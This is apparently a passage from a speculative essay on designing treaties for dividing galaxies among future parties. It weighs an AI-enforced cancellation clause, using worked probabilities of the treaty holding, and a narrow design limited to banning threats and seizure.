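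A cancellation clause could let a future AI void a deal if the AI finds that one side misjudged the terms so badly that it should never have signed. The AI would have to tell such mistakes from ordinary regret over a reasonable deal that turned out badly. The clause also makes the agreement less likely to hold. The utilitarians will sign the treaty over the ten galaxies rather than fight only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of holding. If enforcement is 80 percent reliable, a 10 percent chance that the AI wrongly voids the treaty lowers its chance of holding to 72 percent, and they still sign. A 20 percent chance lowers it to 64 percent, and they fight.

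The narrowest design binds the parties only against threats and seizure, and leaves everything else to ordinary agreements they can revise. It commits them to very little about what is good, so it is the least likely to lock in a moral error they share. They would still need to agree on what counts as a threat, and each owner would remain free to mistreat whoever lived inside its borders. A permanent ban on seizure also makes the starting division permanent, however it came about. The parties could review that division every century, but the treaty has to specify what happens if a review fails. If the old division then stands, whoever it favours has no reason to let the review succeed. If it lapses, the parties return to dividing the galaxies by force.
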